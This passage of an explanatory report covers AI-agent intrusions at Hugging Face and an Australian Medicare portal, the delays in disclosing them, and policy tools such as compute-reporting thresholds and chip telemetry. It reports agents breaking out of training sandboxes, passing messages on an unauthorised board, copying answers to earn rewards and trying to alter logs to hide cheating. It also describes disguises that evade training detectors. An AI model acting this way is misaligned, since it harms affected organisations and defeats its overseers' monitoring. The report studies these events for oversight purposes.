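Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put the wait at 84 days, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The wait is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country's calendar.

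Kwon explained OpenAI's slowness at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The remark implies that OpenAI delayed informing others while it tried to find out more.

The month's wait may not have settled the facts. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but Cybernews later listed credentials among what the agent retrieved. An earlier message would have let Services Australia start checking its own logs in August.

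### The government's part of the delay

Services Australia first looked at the email at 14:12 on Friday 11 September, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff checking every 24 hours should have seen the email within a day, so Thursday's check either did not happen or missed it.

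A weekend followed, as in the accounting firm's example. The cybersecurity team began its initial validation on Monday and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September, with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break in. The agency rated the impact as low. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for digital intelligence, at 17:26 and took the portal offline at 18:00.

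The shutdown came 135 hours, or about five and a half days, after the email arrived. The agency spent about 100 of those hours on the steps after reading the message. Some of this was reasonable caution about an unexpected email in an inbox full of hoaxes. If OpenAI had contacted the Signals Directorate directly, staff could have spent less time checking whether the sender was genuine.

The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers heard about the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it the same day, after one of Gallagher's staff asked by text message whether anyone had involved the institute. The portal was already offline, so this part of the delay did not prolong its exposure, but it may have slowed a check of other government systems, several of which OpenAI's agents had also visited.

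The public learned of the breach later, when Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time. On 18 September, officials had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they did, and the agency's security chief had planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

The table counts days from the start of each intrusion.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
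| Earlier warnings inside OpenAI | 26 May, 27 June, 5 July | None known |
| Agents get in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI notices a problem | 19 July (8 days) | By 12 August (54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (83 days) |
| Victim reads the message | 20 July (9 days) | 11 September (84 days) |
| Containment begins | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 19 July (8 days) | Services Australia takes the portal offline, 15 September (88 days) |
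| Public learns of the breach | 16 July, from Hugging Face (5 days) | 24 September, from the prime minister (97 days) |

The government's handling of the email took up about 6% of the 88 days between the Medicare access and the shutdown. If staff had read the message at once and closed the portal within the hour, the vulnerability would still have been open for 83 days.

OpenAI alone was responsible for the last 29 of the 83 days, starting on 12 August. The government shares responsibility for the first 54, when neither side had noticed the breach, because Services Australia ran the portal and had its own logs, which its staff went through in September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

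The known harm is small. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the portal held statistics that the government describes as non-sensitive. By August it was far too late to stop the agent, whose access had already ended, as far as anyone knows. The delay still mattered because the weakness remained, and anyone else who found it before 15 September could have used it.

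### A later case with faster notice

OpenAI reported another Australian breach much sooner after finding it. The company learned on 29 September that an agent had obtained non-public fire statistics from a web application of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. It reviewed the case for 48 hours and told the authorities on 1 October, Cybernews reports.

OpenAI gave notice two days after discovering the access, compared with 29 days in the Medicare case, but the discovery took longer. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* cites the state's Premier's Department, which believes the access took place in June. That would put the detection delay between 91 and 120 days. After the criticism in September, OpenAI evidently decided to send its emails sooner, but finding an old event in a huge archive is harder to speed up.

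OpenAI's review also found activity on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes health statistics, but accounts of that activity differ. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the contact "entirely normal". Cybernews cites a later report by the Australian broadcaster ABC that hundreds of agents had spent almost a week trying different ways to access the institute's data.

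### Why these delays may not be typical

These cases can't show how long a typical breach by an AI agent goes unnoticed, because somebody eventually found all of them.

Suppose agents get into ten systems in a month. Staff stop six within an hour, find three after 60 days and never find the last. If the press covers only the three late discoveries, a reader will conclude that detection takes 60 days, although most cases took less than an hour. Now suppose staff stop none within an hour, find three after 60 days and never find the other seven. The press carries the same three stories, but 60 days is far too optimistic because most of the intrusions were never found.

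There is evidence for both kinds of error. Published cases probably lean towards long delays, because an agent that staff cut off at once is unlikely to become international news. But Kwon's remark that the Medicare breach might have gone undetected suggests that other breaches have. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. A breach from that month found in October 2026 would have a detection delay of more than ten months, longer than any in the table.

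The incidents are also not independent. OpenAI found the Medicare access through a search that the Hugging Face attack had prompted, and both incidents involved internal models at one company over a few weeks. A developer with different logs and staff might do better or worse.

Even as a single case, the events of 27 June show that the right team can receive an alert, trace it to its source and still leave the agents running. Estimating how often this happens would require records of the alerts that staff correctly dismissed as well as the ones they should have acted on.

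## What reports of training compute tell a government, and when

OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Australian government all learned about the summer's break-ins after the agents had got in. By contrast, a developer can report training compute to a government before the model exists, because it knows in advance roughly how much computation the training run will use.

### Estimating compute before a run

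The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change, so total training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which this formula gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. The formula suits models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the full parameter count would overestimate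 their training compute.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is a chip's average speed as a share of its peak speed. Another of the Commission's examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOPs.

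The developer chooses nearly all of these quantities in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends using compute in AI regulation, points out that companies have a strong reason to estimate carefully, because the most advanced models often need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%.

Nobody can calculate a model's abilities in the same way. More training compute fairly reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but it is harder to predict which skills the model will gain, and some seem to appear suddenly. A developer therefore has to train a model at least partway before testing what it can do. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well prepared the victims are.

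### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOPs. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or after it becomes known that it will.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week notification period begins then. A developer with a lower estimate has to track its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

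The notice can be short. It should give the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. A developer may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, in which case the Commission strongly advises it to add details of the model's design and any forecasts of its test results.

The United States nearly adopted a compute-reporting rule of its own. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Department of Commerce to collect reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOPs. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required companies to report every quarter any such runs planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed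 the rule as unfinished that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Some US states now use the 10^26 figure for a different purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, but none requires developers to tell the state that a run will cross the threshold.

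New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Trump has since set up a voluntary federal scheme and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute brings a model under it, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. Of all these rules, only the EU's required a compute report in late 2026.

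### How much training happens before a notice arrives

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOPs a second, at 40% utilisation. The chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOPs a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in about 3 days and reaches 10^26 in about 29. If the developer sends its notice two weeks after passing the threshold, the run will have used nearly six times that amount of compute.

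| Chips | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 | Compute used two weeks after reaching 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 5.8 × 10^25 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 4.9 × 10^26 |

With a two-week deadline, far more training can go unreported on a large cluster (a group of connected chips) than on a small one. Under the Commission's reading, only a developer that expected to stay below the threshold should give notice this late, for example one that planned a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOPs and then extended it.

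But a developer that estimates its compute in advance can still report after training has begun. If it finishes the estimate the day before training starts and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice arrives on the thirteenth day of training. By then the 100,000 chips have performed 4.5 × 10^25 FLOPs. If the developer makes the estimate when it reserves the chips, three months ahead, the Commission learns of the run at least eleven weeks before it starts.

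Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that this earlier point, when the developer commits resources to the main run, should trigger the notice. They also want clearer guidance on how certain a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. Without that guidance, a developer could call its plans tentative until the run starts.

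The proposed US rule covered runs planned further ahead, but its fixed reporting dates left gaps. A developer planning to start the same run on 1 May would have reported it on 15 April, 16 days before the start, if it had decided on the run by then. If it decided on 16 April, its next report would not have been due until 15 July, 46 days after the run passed 10^26 FLOPs. Even if the bureau sent its questions at once, the answers could have arrived as late as 14 August, two weeks after the end of a 90-day run.

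### What an early report makes possible

With eleven weeks' notice, officials can ask questions while the developer can still change its plans. The US proposal listed several topics, including how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers and who holds the finished *weights*, the parameters someone would have to copy to steal the model. Officials could check these protections before there is anything to steal. A government testing team could also reserve staff and computers, and agree with the developer to test partly trained versions after 30 and 60 days.

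A developer can continue the training run after notifying the Commission, because Article 52 doesn't require it to wait for a reply. An office that took three months to read the notice would therefore lose all the advantage of being told early. The Commission can separately demand information, evaluate a model or require safety measures, but it must first decide to use those powers.

A compute report also contains no information about the model's behaviour during the run. Two models can use the same number of FLOPs even if one completes its tests as intended and the other breaks into a neighbouring network. The Commission would have learned from an accurate, punctual notice from OpenAI that a large model was coming, but not about the agents' unplanned message board.

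The Act's duties are less clear for a model that a company uses only internally. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers such models, with narrow exceptions, but he thinks the practical details are undeveloped.

California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Even if each summary were complete and arrived immediately, the state's information would be about six weeks old on average, much longer than the three days the intrusion at Hugging Face took.

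### The dispute over thresholds

Critics question whether the amount of compute indicates danger well enough to justify rules based on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

One reason is *inference*, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. A model can often do better by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best result. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOPs of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more work at inference. In this illustration, the second model would fall well below the EU's threshold. He finds no duty tied to inference compute in the EU's rules, the revoked US order or the UK's emerging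 code. Inference is also harder to report in advance, because it may be spread over months and many customers.

*Training Compute Thresholds* recommended counting only the compute used in the main training run. In 2024, later training usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case in the paper apart from a small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, so counting only the main run would now miss more of the total.

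The EU counts this later training, and so does California, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. But the EU treats a model as the same model however much further its developer trains it, and Article 52 does not require a second notice at any higher threshold. A developer could therefore report a model once and then make it far more capable with another six months of reinforcement learning.

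Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce non-public outputs towards the smaller model's total, but not the compute used to train the large model. If the large model belongs to another company or predates the rules, the Commission may learn little about where the smaller model's abilities came from.

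Better training methods weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a certain ability halves every year, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOPs to train in 2024 would take 5 × 10^24 in 2027, and its developer would no longer have to report it. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, also objects that these single-number thresholds are a significant departure from technology neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on the technique a product uses.

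Defenders accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and proposes using thresholds only as an initial filter. Officials would use them to choose which models to examine, then use tests of those models to decide which safety measures to require. Better indicators of risk arrive later, because a model must be trained before it can be tested and released before its users can be counted. The paper also argues that compute is hard to manipulate. A developer might make its model score badly on a particular test, but unless its training methods improve, it can't cut training compute substantially without making the model weaker.

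Governments can change their thresholds as training methods improve. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold, and California must reassess its definitions every year from 2027. Bommasani and colleagues, who call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", also want governments to be able to replace the metric itself.

The defence of the compute threshold as a first filter works well for models above it, because a mistaken inclusion means only some paperwork for the developer and some work for officials. It works less well for models that the filter misses, because nothing then triggers the tests meant to correct its errors. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users, but by then the model may already be in wide use.

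Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but create more work. Mondaq's article on Illinois says that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOPs, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With more reports, an office with a fixed staff would take longer to reach each one.

Other proposals in the United States rely less on compute. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would base duties on what a system can do. A model's abilities track its risk more closely than compute does, but a developer can't be sure of them before training, so a notice based on them would tend to come later than one based on compute.

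The AI company Anthropic has proposed a test that would cover companies that do very large training runs and either earn $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Officials could look up last year's revenue before a run starts. But the test would exclude a small company with an unusually efficient method.

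### Checking the reports

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's compute figure is right, or whether a developer should have reported one. *Training Compute Thresholds* found only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOPs by July 2024, although estimates put several others above that threshold. In September 2024, the US government could say only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds for models and computing clusters.

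Developers who keep their models' weights private still rarely publish how much compute they used for training. For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders have to guess how many chips the developer used and for how long. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure for a model estimated at 10^26 FLOPs could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but doesn't require the list to state their compute.

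Cloud providers, which rent out chips, could be a second source of information. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim (2023) that the US government require these providers to verify the identity of customers developing advanced AI, as banks do with account holders. Heim and other colleagues later proposed that providers also keep records, check developers' claims and help enforce the rules.

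A cloud provider already knows three of the four quantities in the hardware formula: the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the rental. Suppose a customer rents the 100,000 chips from the earlier example for 90 days and reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOPs. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 7.8 × 10^26 FLOPs, so utilisation would have been about 1% if the report is correct. The customer may have an innocent explanation, such as using most of the chips to serve its own users. Officials would at least know to ask for one, and the provider would not have had to reveal the model's design or training data.

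The provider may also know earlier, because it learns about a large rental when the customer signs the contract, perhaps months before training. If the law required it to report the contract within a week, officials could hear about the run before the developer had finished its compute estimate. This would help most when the developer reports late or not at all. If the developer reports at the planning stage, the provider's report would help officials verify that information but would not alert them much sooner.

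Splitting a run among cloud providers makes the check harder. If a developer divides a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOPs equally among four providers, each supplies only 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold. The developer still has to report the total, but officials would need to combine all four providers' records to notice that it hadn't. The developer might also have rented the chips through different subsidiaries, which would make the records harder to match.

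The proposed US rule would have covered hardware as well as training runs, requiring a report from anyone acquiring a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. The example's 100,000 chips reach exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have made the cluster reportable. Two sites with half the chips each and a slower connection between them would both have stayed below the limit.

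Cloud reports are less useful for monitoring inference than for monitoring training. Ansari notes that training customers are usually few, large and identifiable, while inference requests are small, numerous and often automatic.

If a developer owns its data centres, no outside provider can contradict its report of training compute. The US rule would have required the developer to report its cluster too, but both figures would have come from the same company. An independent check would need another source of evidence, such as continuous measurements from the chips.

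## Live telemetry from chips, data centres and training runs

Telemetry can show how heavily a developer is using its chips while a training run is still under way, whether the developer rents or owns them.

Chips measure their own power use, temperature and memory use. Data-centre telemetry covers the site's power draw, network traffic and location. The training software produces logs of what the model did, *checkpoints* (saved copies of the unfinished model) and a *loss curve*, which plots the model's errors as training proceeds.

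| Layer | Who holds the data | How often they appear | Analysis needed | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The operator of the servers, sometimes the chip maker | About once a second | Working out what kind of job is running | Question the operator, inspect the chips |
| Data centre | The operator, or a regulator with its own meter | Several times a second for power, on request for location | Comparing the readings with the declared use | Question the operator, visit the site |
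| Training software | The developer | Every training step for loss, every action for logs, at chosen intervals for checkpoints | Reading logs, testing checkpoints | Pause the run, repair a task, return to an earlier checkpoint |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. The chip counter called utilisation measures the share of time a chip is busy, but a busy chip can still run far below its peak speed, so the counter gives only an upper limit for the utilisation in the compute formula. A model's score on its training tasks can also rise because the model has found a way to cheat.

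### Telling training from other work

*Workload classification* uses telemetry to guess whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing something else, such as rendering video. It works because training, unlike running a finished model, involves calculating how each parameter should change and then updating it.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a chip's ordinary counters reveal that it is being used for training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia chip models and read nine counters once a second. Their classifier told training from other work 98.2% of the time, and its accuracy was almost the same with 5 seconds of readings as with 30.

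The researchers then tried to fool the classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, such as slowing the chip down or mixing training with other work. Accuracy averaged 92.2% when they tested each disguise on a classifier that had never seen it, but was only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases. One of the best disguises was to train only a small add-on to the model (a method called LoRA) and hide the brief updates among long stretches of ordinary answers.

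When hidden training is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The classifier mistook about 3% of other jobs for training. If a data centre runs 1,000 innocent jobs and 10 hidden training runs, a regulator would get about 31 false alarms and 10 correct ones. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before each alarm, but would then miss more hidden runs.

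An operator who controls the servers can also falsify the counters, for example by replaying readings from an innocent job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Its detection rate for LoRA training under a disguise it had not seen before is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 48% to 88%. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in power during a parameter update raised the rate to at least 98%. But the researchers designed the rule for this disguise, so it may work less well against a new one.

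A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. With five minutes of data and a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The meter has to take at least two readings a second to catch the rhythm.

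At a 1% false-alarm rate, checking every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. With a full day of data and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the researchers caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they found, which varies the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

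A day-long test would finish soon enough to warn that a run on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example is about to cross the EU's threshold. A run on a million chips would cross it before the test finished.

The power-meter results come entirely from simulated data, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. All three classifiers are research prototypes that rely on a difference between training and inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two may become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already combines them, since the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks between updates. The main categories of ordinary training in Rahman and Tajdari's tests do not include reinforcement learning.

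### Shavit's snapshots and inspections

Workload classification can show that a developer is training something, but not whether the training follows the rules. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to check that afterwards. It has five steps:

1. Governments keep track of who owns each advanced chip.
2. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the copy, and saves it where the owner can't change it.
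3. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must provide the training record that led to those weights. The inspectors verify that the record would have produced them, then check whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on compute.

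The design relies on it being hard to invent a false record that leads to exactly the same weights. Verifying a record is also hard, because repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and might not give identical results. Shavit presents the proposal as a set of open technical problems rather than a finished system.

In his main example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors complete a round of checks every 30 days. They examine enough chips to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. The share of the run's chips that hold at least one snapshot from the latest round is:

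share = 1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days between rounds)

With 0.1 snapshots a day and 30 days between rounds, the share is 95%. Taking ten times as many snapshots would raise it to nearly 100%, so inspectors could examine about 5% fewer chips. They would still come every 30 days, and the detection delay would hardly change.

Weekly inspections would cut the maximum wait after a run ends from 30 days to 7. But at the original snapshot rate, only half of the chips would hold a snapshot from that week, and inspectors would have to examine almost twice as many chips a year. More frequent snapshots would then save inspectors a lot of work, but how soon they discover a run would still depend on when they visit.

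Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could sample the world's 10 million chips monthly and detect training runs of around 10^25 FLOPs. By the same calculation, weekly sampling would take about 440 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

Inspectors who make monthly rounds might not discover a 90-day run until 120 days after it began. By then the developer could have copied the finished model, and Shavit acknowledges that such copies are undetectable. Inspectors could catch a run before it ends by lowering the compute threshold and checking chips continuously, but halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of chips they must examine.

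A chip could instead send each hash to a central server immediately. The data would arrive sooner, but someone would still have to request and verify the training record. Shavit's proposal also keeps physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, usually by damaging it in ways an inspector could see.

Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features the scheme needs. A later proposal, FlexHEG, would build more of the checking into the hardware, so a developer could prove its chips had not performed certain operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, FlexHEG was still at an early design stage in April 2026.

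### Monitoring the location of chips

Live chip monitoring is already available, but it is meant to help data centres find faulty or idle chips. Nvidia made its free service for this, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's servers sends measurements to Nvidia's cloud in near real time. On the two newest generations of chip, the service also checks once a day, or on demand, that nobody has tampered with the chip's configuration.

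When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it stressed that customers could choose whether to install it and that the software could not change how a chip works. Nvidia has since required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, it extended the requirement to all foreign "neoclouds", companies specialising in renting out AI chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date. It says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the single training run in the earlier example used.

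The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers have moved them there through other countries. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explains that Nvidia locates a chip by measuring how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because an operator can't make the signal faster. A slow reply proves little about the chip's location, since the operator could have added delay.

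Congress may require some form of location check for chips. The Chip Security Act would let companies use inspections, written assurances or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that did not require location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version gave the Department of Commerce a year after the law takes effect to write reporting rules. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but it was not yet law, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

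The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. The prototypes and Nvidia's own service are strong evidence that location checks are possible, but neither side has published error rates from large-scale use.

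Location data can reveal a diverted chip much sooner than an annual stock count. But a smuggler may disconnect the chip, and then the only sign is that its reports stop, which also happens when a network fails. TecnoAndroid adds that a chip's location does not reveal who uses it, since a customer in another country can rent it remotely.

### What OpenAI found when it reviewed its training logs

At OpenAI in the spring of 2026, the warning signs were in the logs of what a model did. Chip counters would probably have shown nothing odd, because the chips were training the model as the company intended.

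On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task with links to files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get them by breaking through a shared software server. Four days later, an agent in another run left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and these grew into the message board. The first break-in attempt came 18 days before the internet access that staff noticed in May, and 64 days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

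After the attack, OpenAI reviewed records of millions of attempts at tasks, including the models' written reasoning. It looked closely at a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. Over part of that run, agents increasingly probed computer systems outside their tasks. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data the other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

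Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied the answer and earned a reward. Each such reward that goes unnoticed makes similar cheating more likely.

Someone reading the logs in May could have withdrawn the impossible spreadsheet task, closed the route through the server and stopped rewarding answers obtained through it. If the behaviour had already spread, OpenAI could have returned to an earlier checkpoint and lost only days or weeks of training. Instead, on 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it.

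However, OpenAI wrote its labels with hindsight, which it says helped it find more of the relevant behaviour. A reviewer who knows about the message board will recognise an early note as its beginning, but in May the note might have looked like a stray file. The published trends also cover only one run, so they don't show how often such behaviour rises in runs that cause no harm.

A live monitor might also have counted the wrong thing. Suppose agents send 100 unauthorised messages per 10,000 tasks throughout a run, but the number of serious ones rises from 1 to 10. A CUSUM test on the total would find no change. A test on serious messages could detect the rise, but only if someone had defined "serious" beforehand.

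Some warnings could be recognised without hindsight. For example, an agent that tries to reach the internet from a system designed to prevent this is breaking a rule that existed before the run. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of some agents, but mostly those its own staff used for coding rather than models in training.

It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, including reinforcement learning and evaluations. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging a problem, and the most serious alerts will page someone at any hour. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a pause would come within about an hour of the flag, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

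OpenAI is also setting severity levels for problems during training. Depending on the level, staff would contain the problem at once, correct it during the run or wait until the next run. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page. These are targets and plans, and they don't shorten the time before the monitor first flags a problem.

### Secrecy, cost and authority

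Developers have reason to worry that monitoring could expose trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari say their counters contain no weights, training data or settings, and Shavit's inspectors would mostly handle hashes. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and even text that users had typed, so detailed power recordings need protection too. A regulator could reduce the risk by analysing the recordings inside the data centre and sending out only the results.

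Behaviour logs are more sensitive because they contain the training tasks and the model's answers. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders, though it says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. A developer can guard against such tampering by keeping those logs out of the model's reach, but outsiders still have to trust the developer.

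The burden of monitoring depends on the method. Reading the ordinary counters doesn't noticeably slow a chip, but a more detailed tool that Rahman and Tajdari considered makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long. External probes need access to the hardware and probably regular visits by the regulator's staff. Shavit's snapshots could hold up an entire training run each time one chip pauses, which is another reason to take them rarely.

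Few of these systems give anyone the power to stop a run. Nvidia's software can only read data, and the company says its chips have no off switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft of the Chip Security Act postponed requirements for telemetry and for slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. An attacker might use a remote off switch, and China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned whether even location checks could serve as a secret way into its systems. Without such a switch, a regulator that detects a forbidden run has to order the operator to stop it, so an alert within a day helps little if the order takes a month.

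### Decisions that need live data

Telemetry is most useful when officials or developers can still change a run. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips declares that it is using 20,000 for training and the rest to serve customers. At the speeds in the earlier example, 20,000 chips would take about 14 days to reach 10^25 FLOPs. If the company is really training on 60,000, it will get there in less than 5 days. A quarterly report might reach officials after the run had ended, but reliable chip readings could reveal the difference on the first day. Officials who asked about it on the second day would have almost three days before the run crossed the threshold.

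With live data, inspectors could also visit a suspicious site immediately instead of waiting for the next round. But chip readings can't justify stopping a declared run over dangerous model behaviour. That decision requires the training logs, which normally only the developer has. A developer with these logs can pause a run within the hour, repair a faulty task or choose a checkpoint from before the behaviour spread.

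Other decisions don't need data this fresh. If officials take two months to decide whether a model needs an outside evaluation, a weekly summary would serve them almost as well as a live feed.

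## Checking models in use: before, soon after and long after they act

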